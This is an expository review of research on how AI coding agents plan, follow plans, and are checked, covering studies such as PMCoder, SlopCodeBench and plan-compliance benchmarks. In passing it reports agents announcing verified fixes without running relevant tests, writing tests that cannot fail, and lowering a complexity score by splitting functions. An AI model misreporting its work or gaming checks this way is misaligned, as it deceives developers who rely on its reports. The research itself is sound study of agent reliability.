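Having a model write out steps before writing code is older than today's coding agents. Self-Planning, a 2023 method, prompts a model to list the steps of a solution and then has the same model turn them into code. Later systems such as MapCoder use separate agents for planning and coding, though the same model often runs both.

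### What real plan files contain

Some developers save their agents' plans and commit them alongside the code. In *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026) searched 36,710 open-source projects for plan files in the folders where Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini might store them. They found 85 files, averaging 876 words each, in ten projects.

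Most of the files are lists of steps with some supporting detail. Of the 85, 54 have a section on implementation steps, 46 on the files or locations involved, 40 on testing and validation, and 26 on architecture and design. The most common jobs are refactoring and migration, and only six plans are mainly for fixing a bug. None is mainly for clarifying requirements or comparing designs.

Fewer than half of the plans have a section on testing, although a plan can also mention a test inside one of its steps. In one of the better examples, the developers of a WordPress plugin wanted to move their automated tests to a new service, and their plan has the agent prove that the new service works before retiring the old one.

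The files also rarely change. Of the 85, 78 appear in only one commit, so they look more like records of a job than documents anyone kept up to date. However, the sample is very lopsided. One Salesforce project supplied 66 of the files, 64 of them from a single developer. Most plans also probably never leave the developer's machine, so the sample would miss them. Abubakar and colleagues did not test whether the plans improved the work. They suggest comparing changes made with and without a plan on how quickly they are merged and how often they are later reverted.

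### The arithmetic of splitting a task

If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Writing the steps down does not change this number, because the agent had to get the same ten steps right anyway.

Splitting a task makes it possible to check each step before starting the next. Suppose a task has ten steps, each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, a perfect check follows every step, and the agent may retry a failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.05² = 0.25% of the time, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5%. In general, with n steps, success probability p per attempt and up to r retries per step, the probability that the whole task succeeds is [1 − (1 − p)^(r+1)]^n.

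A single check at the end is much less useful, because one failure sends the agent back to the beginning:

| Arrangement | Whole task succeeds | Average steps run |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60% | 10 |
| One perfect check at the end, one retry of everything | 84% | 14 |
| A perfect check after each step, one retry per step | 97.5% | 10.5 |

Splitting a task helps mainly because it allows checks along the way. Smaller steps might also be easier, which would help even without checks, but to reach 97.5% overall that way, the agent would have to succeed at each step 99.75% of the time.

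Real tasks violate both assumptions. First, retries are not independent of the original attempts, since a model that has misread a requirement may well misread it again. If a retry works only half the time, each step succeeds 97.5% of the time and the whole task 78%. But in the PAUSE experiment, only 4% of failed Qwen3-coder runs recovered when they simply continued from an earlier point.

The steps also depend on one another. If the only possible failure is a misunderstanding that ruins all ten steps, and it happens 5% of the time, the task succeeds 95% of the time with no checks. In that case, the agent should check its understanding at the start and could skip the other nine checks. More commonly, an early mistake makes later steps harder, or the agent does them correctly but for the wrong design.

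Checks can also be wrong. Zhang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution*, had a model write scripts that reproduced bugs from SWE-bench Verified, then reran the scripts after the agent's edits. In a subset of runs, the scripts indicated a fix in 18 of the 20 that passed the hidden tests, but also in 5 of the 18 that failed them. Suppose a check with these error rates followed each of the ten steps, and the agent redid any rejected step once and kept the second attempt. The whole task would succeed about 81% of the time, compared with 60% without checks and 97.5% with perfect checks. This is a rough illustration, since the error rates come from only 38 runs.

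A check can be unreliable because the agent wrote it. Zhang and colleagues looked at nine early runs that ended with the agent announcing a verified fix. Some agents had printed a success message without running a relevant test, and some had written tests that could not fail.

An accurate check can also run at the wrong time. In the rounding example, the invoice tests fail if they run after the agent corrects the function but before it removes the workaround. An agent that treats this as a failed step might undo a correct change. It would be better to combine the two edits into one step and run the tests afterwards, so a plan with more steps isn't necessarily better.

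### PMCoder: a plan with and without a memory

The reproduction scripts are part of PMCoder, an agent that Zhang and colleagues built to combine a plan with a record of past work. It works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the model splits the bug report into subtasks. Each belongs to one of four phases: exploration, hypothesis, implementation or verification.
2. After every action, fixed rules work out which phase the agent is in and which subtasks it has finished.
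3. If the agent seems stuck, for example because it keeps editing one file or repeating one command, the planner marks the subtask as failed and adds recovery steps, such as restoring the file.
4. A separate memory stores what the agent has read and tried, and retrieves the entries that suit the current phase.
5. The harness appends the current subtask and the retrieved entries to the latest tool result. The agent may ignore them.

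If a bug has a working reproduction script, the harness reruns it after edits, up to four times. PMCoder won't count verification as finished while the script still reproduces the bug.

Zhang and colleagues switched the plan and the memory on and off separately. They ran each combination three times on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder, keeping the harness and budget the same.

| Configuration | Average tasks solved, out of 500 | Resolution rate |
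|---|---|---|
| Neither | 142.3 | 28.5% |
| Plan only | 148.7 | 29.7% |
| Memory only | 150.7 | 30.1% |
| Plan and memory | 167.3 | 33.5% |

The plan alone added about six tasks, which is hard to distinguish from noise because the three runs with neither component ranged from 139 to 144. The plan and memory together added 25, about ten more than the sum of their separate gains, and this extra gain was statistically significant (p = 0.011).

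One Django bug shows why the planner and the memory might work better together. Django failed to pass a "flush" command through to the output stream, so progress messages appeared late. Both the plain agent and PMCoder found the cause. The plain agent then wrongly concluded that it wasn't allowed to change Django's core classes, and patched the wrong file. PMCoder edited the right file but corrupted it. The planner then had it restore the file, the memory supplied its earlier diagnosis, and it made the correct fix. PMCoder solved this bug in two runs out of three, and the plain agent never did.

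Across all runs, PMCoder repeated failed commands half as often as the plain agent. It gave up or submitted an empty patch in 2.7% of runs, compared with 8.3% for the plain agent. These failures happen when an agent loses track of a long job, and a list written at the start can't prevent them unless the agent is reminded of it at the right moment.

PMCoder's results also suggest that checks matter. In one pair of runs, it resolved 34.6% of the 185 tasks with a working reproduction script, compared with 24.3% for the plain agent. On the other 315 tasks, the rates were 33.7% and 29.8%. Bugs that a script can reproduce may differ from the others in other ways, so the scripts may not explain the whole difference in gains.

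PMCoder helped little with the hardest bugs. Of 45 tasks people had estimated would take more than an hour, the plain agent solved none and PMCoder solved two. The full system also solved 16 more tasks than the plain agent when both used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 14 more when both used Claude Haiku 4.5, but Zhang and colleagues ran those comparisons only once and did not test the plan by itself.

### Separating the planner from the coder

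PMCoder uses the same model to plan and to code. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether planning and coding are separate abilities, using a planner and a coder that can differ. The planner reads a problem and writes a plan, and the coder reads both and writes the code. Using the same model for both jobs tests whether a model benefits from its own plan, and changing only the planner tests whether the coder benefits from a better one.

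The study used 175 programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 217 tasks from Code2Bench, each of which asks for a single function. The planner had to write a short numbered plan covering data structures, control flow and edge cases, without code, alternatives or any sign of deliberation. Each planner wrote three plans per problem, and the scores below are averages over the three. For comparison, the coder also attempted each problem once without a plan.

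| Model writing the code | No plan | Its own plan | GPT-5.6-Sol's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6% | 25.0% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.4% | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30.3% | 27.6% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.7% | 50.7% | 72.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.1% | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 65.7% | 66.9% | – |

These are scores on LiveCodeBench. A model's own plan usually did not help. Across both benchmarks, it raised the score in 11 of 28 comparisons with the same model using no plan, and lowered it in the other 17. Many of the differences are small. GPT-5.6-Sol's gain on LiveCodeBench amounts to two puzzles, although it gained 4.3 points on Code2Bench. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's loss on LiveCodeBench is harder to dismiss because it is equivalent to 15 puzzles.

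Plans from GPT-5.6-Sol helped every other model in the table and doubled the smallest model's score. In the PAUSE results, too, a stronger model's plan helped far more than the agent's own. Plans from a weaker model could lower scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 58.3% on LiveCodeBench without a plan and 50.9% with plans from Qwen3.5-27B, an older model of the same size.

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and coding are separable to a considerable extent. In 27 of 44 pairings between different models of similar size or standing, the coder did at least as well with the other model's plan as with its own. Within each group, the same planner was usually best for every coder. Both DeepSeek models beat GPT-5.6-Sol on LiveCodeBench when working from its plans.

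One puzzle shows that a model can write a good plan without being able to implement it. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Ministral-3, each failed the puzzle on their own, which was about the smallest and largest elements of short subsequences of an array. Qwen3 planned to sort the array and count how often each element would be the smallest or largest. It couldn't turn this plan into working code, but Ministral-3 could. Ministral-3's own plan used a different method, and neither model could write a correct program from it.

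These numbers are limited evidence about coding agents. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' thinking modes, where most current models would do their planning. They also had each planner write only a finished plan, without exploring or correcting itself, so the experiment measures the value of the written plan, not of the thinking that would normally produce it. A model forced to commit to a plan early may do worse than one that works out its approach while writing the code. The puzzles are also self-contained, so the planner had no existing code to read, and nobody revised the plan after a test failed.

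### SlopCodeBench: a plan-first prompt on growing projects

A good design often helps only later, when somebody has to extend the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around this, with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint the agent receives a new specification and must extend the program it wrote earlier. The files remain, but the conversation starts over, so a plan survives only if the agent saved it in a file.

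In one problem, the agent builds a code search tool that at first searches only Python files, for exact text or simple patterns. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into the first version has to rewrite much of it later. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent has to choose the internal design.

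The benchmark reports three pass rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out those earlier tests, and the core rate uses only tests of the main features in the specification. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of checkpoints under the strict rule and 28.1% in isolation. Roughly half of the checkpoints it passed in isolation therefore failed because of earlier requirements, which shows that the steps aren't independent. None of the 15 models passed every checkpoint of any problem.

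Orlanski and colleagues also measure two kinds of decline in the code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the function, and SLOC is its number of lines of code. Erosion is the fraction of the program's total mass that is in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a function with a CC of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 200. If the rest of the program is ten small functions with a mass of 9 each, erosion is 200/290, or 0.69.

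Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, with each line counted once. Code from agents averaged 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-maintained Python projects. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs.

Orlanski and colleagues then tested whether a better prompt would help. The plain prompt told the agent to solve the specification completely and keep track of its dependencies. The plan-first prompt did this to three OpenAI models:

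| Model | Strict pass rate | Core pass rate | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% to 8.2% (−3.1 points) | 60.7% to 62.2% | 0.64 to 0.55 | $0.66 to $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% to 9.7% (−1.0) | 62.8% to 63.3% | 0.51 to 0.39 | $0.72 to $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% to 8.2% (−6.6) | 66.8% to 67.3% | 0.49 to 0.29 | $1.51 to $1.61 |

The code was tidier and slightly more expensive, and the three models passed 6, 2 and 13 fewer checkpoints under the strict rule. Each figure comes from one run of the benchmark, and checkpoints in the same problem tend to pass or fail together, so the smaller drops could easily be noise.

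This is not a test of planning, because only one sentence in the prompt mentions a plan: "Before coding plan out what you need to implement." It is followed by instructions to write a simple solution, make sure it is correct and refactor it, and then by a list of style rules, such as avoiding heavy nesting, unusual defensive checks and "a ton of helper methods". The prompt doesn't specify a kind of plan or require the agent to save one. The models also ran at high reasoning effort, so they may well have planned under the plain prompt too.

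A third prompt suggests that most of the plan-first prompt's effect came from its style rules. This "anti-slop" prompt has much the same rules but doesn't ask for a plan. It cut erosion further, to 0.42, 0.28 and 0.21, and changed the strict pass rate by 0.0, −1.5 and −5.6 points. GPT 5.5 therefore lost almost as many checkpoints without the planning sentence as with it. The strict rate may have fallen because a rule against defensive checks discourages code for unusual inputs, which the hidden tests cover. That would fit the plan-first results, where the core pass rate rose slightly while the strict rate fell.

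Both prompts produced cleaner code at the start, but neither did much to prevent its decline. In most cases, the code still got worse as the project grew.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) later tested four newer models on 35 of the same benchmark's 36 problems, without the plan-first prompt. The models were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. After every turn that changed code, some agents received a general reminder to keep the code readable and well tested. Others received the same reminder plus a list of the functions they had just changed whose complexity was above 6.

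The reminder alone lowered final erosion by 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the model. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, including for GPT-6 Luna, which had erosion of about 0.70 with the reminder. The complexity reports had no detectable effect on the share of hidden tests that any model passed. When the agents also received reports on untested lines, the pooled estimate was a change of −1.7 points, with an uncertainty range from −3.6 to +0.1, so the combined reports may slightly lower the pass rate.

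Repeated measurement therefore seems to control erosion, at least as the benchmark defines it, much better than a request at the start. But an agent can lower the score just by splitting large functions. In the example above, splitting the large function into four smaller ones would reduce erosion from 0.69 to zero without removing any branches. When Chapados and colleagues reversed this kind of splitting in their calculations, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. Some of the simplification was real, though, because those models also wrote code with 14% to 21% fewer branches.

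*Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares two architectures under four sets of instructions and finds that how much a prompt changes code structure depends on which architecture the agent is editing.

### Writing the specification first

In spec-driven development, developers write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code, according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026). The main argument for this approach is that agents fill gaps in their instructions with their own assumptions, and a specification lets a person find the gaps first. Wording can matter too. One practitioner's team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

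A specification is also the easiest kind of plan to turn into a check. In the rounding example, "no invoice total changes" translates directly into a test, which would catch an agent that corrects the function but forgets the workaround. But somebody has to think of including that requirement, and an agent that writes the specification from the bug report alone would probably cover only the discount.

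Developers have to decide how much detail to include in a specification. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 21 practitioners and 470,795 specification files from public projects. It finds that implementation details may help the agent but make the specification go out of date sooner. For example, if the rounding specification names the shared function, it becomes wrong when somebody renames the function, while the rule about half a cent stays true. The practitioners mostly described checking code against its specification only when they finished a change, so nobody may notice if the two later stop matching.

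There is less evidence on whether a specification makes the code more correct. In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent works out how a program should behave and records it in a file, and a second agent then builds the program from scratch. Compared with an agent without the file, the second agent started writing code earlier and produced programs that were 7% to 29% larger. *SpecFirst* interprets the extra code as more complete implementation, but the programs could also be larger because their code is more verbose.

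Writing the specification first does not guarantee that a person has thought the task through. In GitHub's Spec Kit, a popular tool for specification-first development, the agent drafts the specification from a short description and the developer reviews it. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of student projects, found 27 prompts that asked an agent to write a specification. The median prompt was 120 words long, and the shortest was "you can write the spec". In six of the projects, agents had committed every specification.

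Having a specification also didn't mean that the code could be traced to it. Only 39% of the lines the students and their agents added came from commits that pointed to an existing specification. The share was above 90% in four projects and zero in another, partly because its commits rarely carried the label the researchers used to trace them.

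## Whether agents carry out the plans they state

An agent can write a good plan and then not follow it. In the rounding example, it might plan to correct the shared function, remove the half-cent workaround and run the invoice tests, but then correct only the function, see the checkout page show 71 cents, and report that it has finished. A developer who approved the plan would reasonably assume that the change had not broken the invoices, although the agent never opened the invoice code.

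### Why a plan is only advice

A model chooses each action afresh, based on the plan and the rest of the text in its context window. The plan makes some actions more likely but, unlike a harness rule that blocks edits, it doesn't rule any out.

The history h also keeps growing while p stays the same length. A 300-word plan is a tenth of a 3,000-word prompt, but only 0.5% of the text once the agent has 60,000 words of code, test output and error messages in its context. Language models tend to use material from earlier in a long context less reliably, although a small share of the text can still have a large influence. *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) gives this unreliability as one reason why agents depart from plans. Another reason is training, since a model that has learned one routine for fixing bugs may follow it even when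 the plan describes a different one.

Agents' compliance with instruction files gives some indication of how closely they follow written text such as a stated plan. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 6,541 commits by coding agents in 268 projects against those projects' written instructions. Average compliance was 59.8% across the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could test this way. Agents followed many instructions in every commit and many others in none. If they forgot instructions at random, more instructions would have been followed in only some commits. Some of the instructions that agents always followed may describe things they would have done anyway.

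### How to score compliance

Liu and colleagues tested plans on SWE-agent, a harness whose standard prompt tells the model to fix a bug in four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduction: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code.
4. Validation: run the reproduction test and write further tests to check the patch.

They ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, under eight settings. One setting used the standard plan and another no plan. The others removed a phase, added one, changed the order, or repeated the plan during the run. These runs, plus those on a small set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, produced 16,991 trajectories. The paper's conclusion gives a total of 21,120, and repeat runs of the standard plan would account for most of the difference.

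A program labels each action with its phase and computes three numbers. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan and S the set of phases in the trajectory.

- Phases covered is |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|, the share of planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order kept is L / |Φ|, where L is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances come in the planned order.
- No extra phases is |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|, which falls below 1 when the agent does something that isn't in the plan.

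The overall score is the cube root of their product, so a low value on one lowers the whole score.

In one trajectory, the agent tried to reproduce the bug in steps 1 to 4, navigated the code in steps 5 to 7, first tried to edit it at step 8 and first validated the patch at step 10. It covered all four phases, so the first number is 1. The plan puts navigation before reproduction, so only three phases (reproduction, patch and validation) are in the right order, and the second number is 3/4. If no action fell outside the plan, the third is 1 and the overall score is the cube root of 0.75, or about 0.91, even though the patch did not fix the bug.

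Another agent read files for three steps, made one edit and submitted it. It covered two of the four phases, and because missing phases also lower the order score, it scores 0.5 for both coverage and order. Its overall score is still 0.63, so an agent can skip half the plan and get a moderate score.

The score measures the kind of work the agent did, not its quality, so even a test that cannot fail counts as validation. An agent that completes all four phases in order but also follows good practice by running the project's existing tests scores only 0.93.

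### Compliance and success

The models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small carried out the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini usually skipped the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-V3 almost never did anything outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied with the plan significantly more on the tasks they solved than on those they failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied more on the tasks it failed, though the difference was not significant, apparently because it skipped reproduction on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Because difficulty affects both compliance and success, comparing solved with failed tasks can't show whether following the plan helps.

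The differences are also small for most models. Each cell in the table gives average compliance on solved tasks, then on failed ones, measured against the plan the agent received.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction removed | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| Validation removed | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
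| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |
| Patch before reproduction | 0.73 / 0.78 | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Standard plan with reminders | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a gap larger than 0.05. In several settings, many of its runs ended early because it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness could not run. A run that stops early covers few phases and fixes no bug, so much of the gap may have little to do with planning.

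### Changing the plan

A better test is to change the plan and see what happens to the success rate.

Without a plan, all four models solved fewer tasks. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which mostly kept to a similar routine anyway. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, which tended to go straight from reading to patching. Both had also followed the plan rather loosely when given one, so a plan can apparently improve an agent's work even if the agent doesn't follow it closely.

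Removing a phase affected the models differently. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini solved notably fewer tasks without the reproduction phase. GPT-5 mini also did much worse without validation, because it submitted wrong patches that validation would have caught. DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip validation unless instructed to do it, did only slightly worse without that phase.

Liu and colleagues tested two versions of the plan with added phases. The first had the agent run the project's existing tests at the beginning and the end. This made little difference to Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which already ran such tests without being told, but DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer tasks. Its early test runs produced long output, and it turned to fixing the test environment instead of finding the bug. The second version had the agent summarise its changes before submitting, which had little effect on any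 model except DeepSeek-R1.

The reordered plan put patching the code before writing a reproduction test. With it, DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 tasks instead of 191, but Liu and colleagues found that the gain could be due to chance. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse. Devstral-small mostly kept reproducing the bug first, and its order score on solved tasks was 0.75, the score an agent would get under the new plan by following the old order. Its near-perfect order score under the standard plan is therefore weak evidence that it follows plans, because that plan matched what it tends to do anyway.

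Reminders were the most useful change. When the harness put the standard plan back into the context every five steps, all four models succeeded more often. DeepSeek-V3 also complied more, but the other three complied about as much as before, so their gains must have come from something the compliance score doesn't measure. Liu and colleagues observe that the reminders stopped agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories. PMCoder's planner, which appended the current subtask to the latest tool result, may have helped for the same reason.

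### When an incomplete plan does worse than none

Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan with a missing phase can hurt more than having no plan. The trajectories suggest that the models treated such a plan as complete and so were more likely to skip the missing phase. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote a reproduction test by default when they had no plan, but did so less consistently when given a plan that listed every phase except reproduction.

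The same could happen with any plan a developer approves. If a plan for the rounding bug lists the function and the checkout tests, an agent that would normally search for other callers may skip that search.

DeepSeek-R1 is weaker evidence for this conclusion, even though its performance fell the most. The model produced malformed tool calls in 349 of the 500 tasks when the plan omitted reproduction, and in 413 when the plan merely added a summary at the end. A request for a summary should not affect how well an agent finds bugs, so the model probably handles changes to its prompt badly.

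Without a plan, agents solved 96 tasks that they had failed with the standard plan, counting each model separately. In the cases that Liu and colleagues inspected, the agent had written a reproduction test because the plan required one, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. Without the plan, the agent skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. They warn that it may have recalled the patch from memory.

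Chance explains most of the 96 tasks. Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, and agents failed all three times on only 31 of them. Even those 31 may include lucky successes. The same filter left 32 tasks that agents solved only when the plan omitted validation. The agents validated their patches in those runs anyway, so skipping validation can't be why they succeeded.

Chance affects the other comparisons too. Across the three runs with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini got the same result every time on 80% of tasks, DeepSeek-V3 on 65%, Devstral-small on 62% and DeepSeek-R1 on 57%. Some runs differed significantly in how many tasks they solved, even though nothing had changed between them. Average compliance varied much less between runs, and it hardly changed when Liu and colleagues kept only the tasks with consistent results. They report that reminders still helped on those tasks.

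Compliance was 13% lower on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over the agents. The DeepSeek models often went back and forth between reading and patching without reaching validation. Agents also gave up early on writing reproduction tests and relied on the project's existing tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that these tasks are harder and that the models are less likely to have seen them in training, but the comparison can't separate the two causes. It also covers only 31 tasks. The four models solved so few of the 266 Python tasks that Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This selection favours the standard plan in any comparison of success rates.

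### Plans that agents write themselves

The plans in those experiments came from the harness and were the same for every bug. In plan mode, the agent writes a plan for one particular task, which might seem easier to keep to. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three models on SWE-bench Verified, two sets of web tasks and a set of simulated household tasks. Each model first chose one of four planning modes:

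- Predefined: write a complete list of steps and never change it.
- Sequential: carry out one step, look at the result and revise the remaining steps if necessary.
- Hierarchical: divide the task into subgoals and smaller tasks, and give these to separate workers.
- Search: write several competing plans, try each from a fresh start and let a judge pick the best result.

Oota and colleagues then compared three conditions. In the first, the agent worked step by step without a plan. In the second, it chose a mode and wrote a plan, and the harness placed that plan in the context of the same step-by-step agent. In the third, the harness enforced the chosen mode, for example by itself handing out the subgoals of a hierarchical plan.

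To see whether agents kept to a plan that was only text, a rule-based program matched each step of the plan to the agent's actions. A run passed only if the program could match every step in the planned order. Extra actions in between did not matter, and neither did whether an action worked. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
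|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.4% | 33.4% | 25.6% | 15.5% | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.1% | 33.3% | 13.3% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 0.0% |

These agents carried out their whole plan, in order, on at most a quarter of coding tasks. The rates were similar for household tasks (22% to 27%) and higher for web tasks (28% to 68%).

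Agents may complete longer plans less often simply because those plans have more steps to miss, not because the agents forget them. If Qwen carried out each step with a probability of 0.73, regardless of the step's position in the plan, it would complete 24% of plans with four or five steps, 13% of those with six or seven, and 6% of those with eight to ten, taking the middle of each range. The actual figures are 22.3%, 13.6% and 5.9%. The success of reminders is better evidence that a plan's influence fades.

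The measure is also strict and rather unreliable. It counts a sensible change of plan as a failure, even in sequential mode, where agents are meant to revise their plans. Agents had at most 24 steps in the environment, so some may have run out of steps before finishing. It also isn't always clear what counts as following a plan. In one household task, the plan was to put a pillow on the sofa and then fetch a second one, but the agent tried to pick up both pillows before carrying either to the sofa.

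Two people judged 100 household runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was 0.35. The program's kappa was 0.31 with one person and 0.34 with the other, so it agreed with them about as weakly as they agreed with each other.

### What enforcing a plan adds

Agents solved considerably more coding tasks when the plan was enforced than when it was put in the context. On SWE-bench Verified, all three models did best in the hierarchical mode.

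| Model | No plan | Plan as text | Enforced hierarchical plan | Three attempts without a plan, judge picks one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4% | 36.0% | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 22.3% | 33.0% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 12.7% | 12.6% | 29.0% | – |

When given as text, the agent's own plan helped Qwen somewhat and had no effect on the other two models, much like the self-written plans in earlier experiments. Oota and colleagues attribute the larger gains from the hierarchical mode to execution that follows the plan's structure. Some of the improvement probably comes from extra computation, because this mode calls the model more often and generally uses more tokens. Three attempts without a plan produced most of that gain for Qwen and nearly half of it for DeepSeek.

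The agents almost never finished the enforced hierarchical plans. Within its budget, DeepSeek completed 16% of the steps and Qwen 27%, and both finished the whole plan on fewer than 1% of tasks. The harness guaranteed that agents started work in the planned order, but not that they reached the end. This mode still performed best of the four, but plan completion doesn't explain why.

The models were also poor at choosing a mode. When the harness enforced the mode DeepSeek had picked for each task, it solved 41.5% of the coding tasks, less than if it had always used the hierarchical mode. Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks and found that the real choices did no better than the shuffled ones on any benchmark. Letting the models think before they chose didn't reliably help.

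### What a person approves

Reviewing a plan lets a developer notice that it patches the wrong file or omits the invoices before the agent starts editing. A correction at this point also gives the agent information from outside its own reasoning. But in most tools, approval lets the agent start without ensuring that its later edits match the plan.

A plan that reads well is also weak evidence that the work will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model score plans for household tasks from 0 to 3 without seeing the outcomes. The scores were almost unrelated to success, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. DeepSeek's text-only plans averaged 2.84, yet it completed only 48% of the tasks. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which limits how strong a correlation could be, and an engineer who knows the code should be a better judge than a model that sees only the plan. Still, a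 reviewer who approves nearly every plan because it looks sensible is in much the same position as that model.

The finished change therefore needs its own check. In the rounding example, a developer can compare the work with the plan by checking whether the agent changed the invoice module and ran the invoice tests after its last edit. These comparisons don't show whether the amounts are right, so the developer also has to confirm that 70.5 cents becomes 71 on the checkout page and that a tax line of 70.1 cents still comes to 70. This check matters just as much when the agent followed the plan, because the person who approved it may not have known about the workaround either.

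An agent may depart from its plan for good or bad reasons. Suppose it opens the invoice module and finds that another team's code also relies on the half-cent workaround. It would be right to stop and change the plan. But if it skips the invoice tests without learning anything new, its plan never described what it was going to do. Both runs would get a low compliance score, so Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance to watch for problems and advise against training agents simply to maximise it.

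Readers can often distinguish these cases by examining the trajectory. A justified change usually follows a specific discovery, such as a failing test or an unexpected caller, and the agent uses that discovery in its later actions. A practitioner's post, tianpan.co's *Plan-and-Execute Is Marketing, Not Contract* (2026), suggests making the agent call a dedicated function whenever it departs from the plan, to record the step it is dropping, the reason and the replacement. The post reports no test of this idea. An agent that has lost track of its plan won't report a departure, so the harness would need to detect missing steps independently, as PMCoder's fixed rules try to do.

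The recorded reason may also be wrong. Stated reasoning is called faithful when it reflects what led the model to act. Faithfulness is harder to check than compliance because a trajectory shows actions but not their causes. This problem arises in Liu and colleagues' study with the patches that agents got right only without a plan. The model may have worked out the fix or remembered it, and it could write the same convincing diagnosis in either case. A developer can't tell which happened by reading the explanation, but can check the facts in it. If the agent says it kept the workaround because the invoice tests fail without it, the developer can remove the workaround and run the tests.

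## Exploring several solutions before settling on one

An agent that carries out its plan perfectly will still fail if the plan chose the wrong fix. One safeguard is to consider several fixes first. An agent can do this in three ways, which differ in cost and in how much evidence they produce:

- Comparing options in prose means describing several fixes, weighing them and implementing one. This is cheap, but the agent has to choose by judgement alone because it hasn't run any of them.
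- Making several full attempts means working through the task from the start more than once and producing a finished patch each time. A person, a test or a model then has to choose a patch.
- Searching with feedback from execution means running code after each attempt, and using the result to decide whether to stop, change the edit or look somewhere else.

### Three options that share a mistake

Suppose a developer asks for three ways to fix the rounding bug, and the agent offers these:

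1. On the checkout page, add half a cent to the discount before calling the shared function.
2. Stop calling the shared function from the checkout page, and round the discount there instead.
3. Write a new helper function for rounding discounts, and have the checkout page call it.

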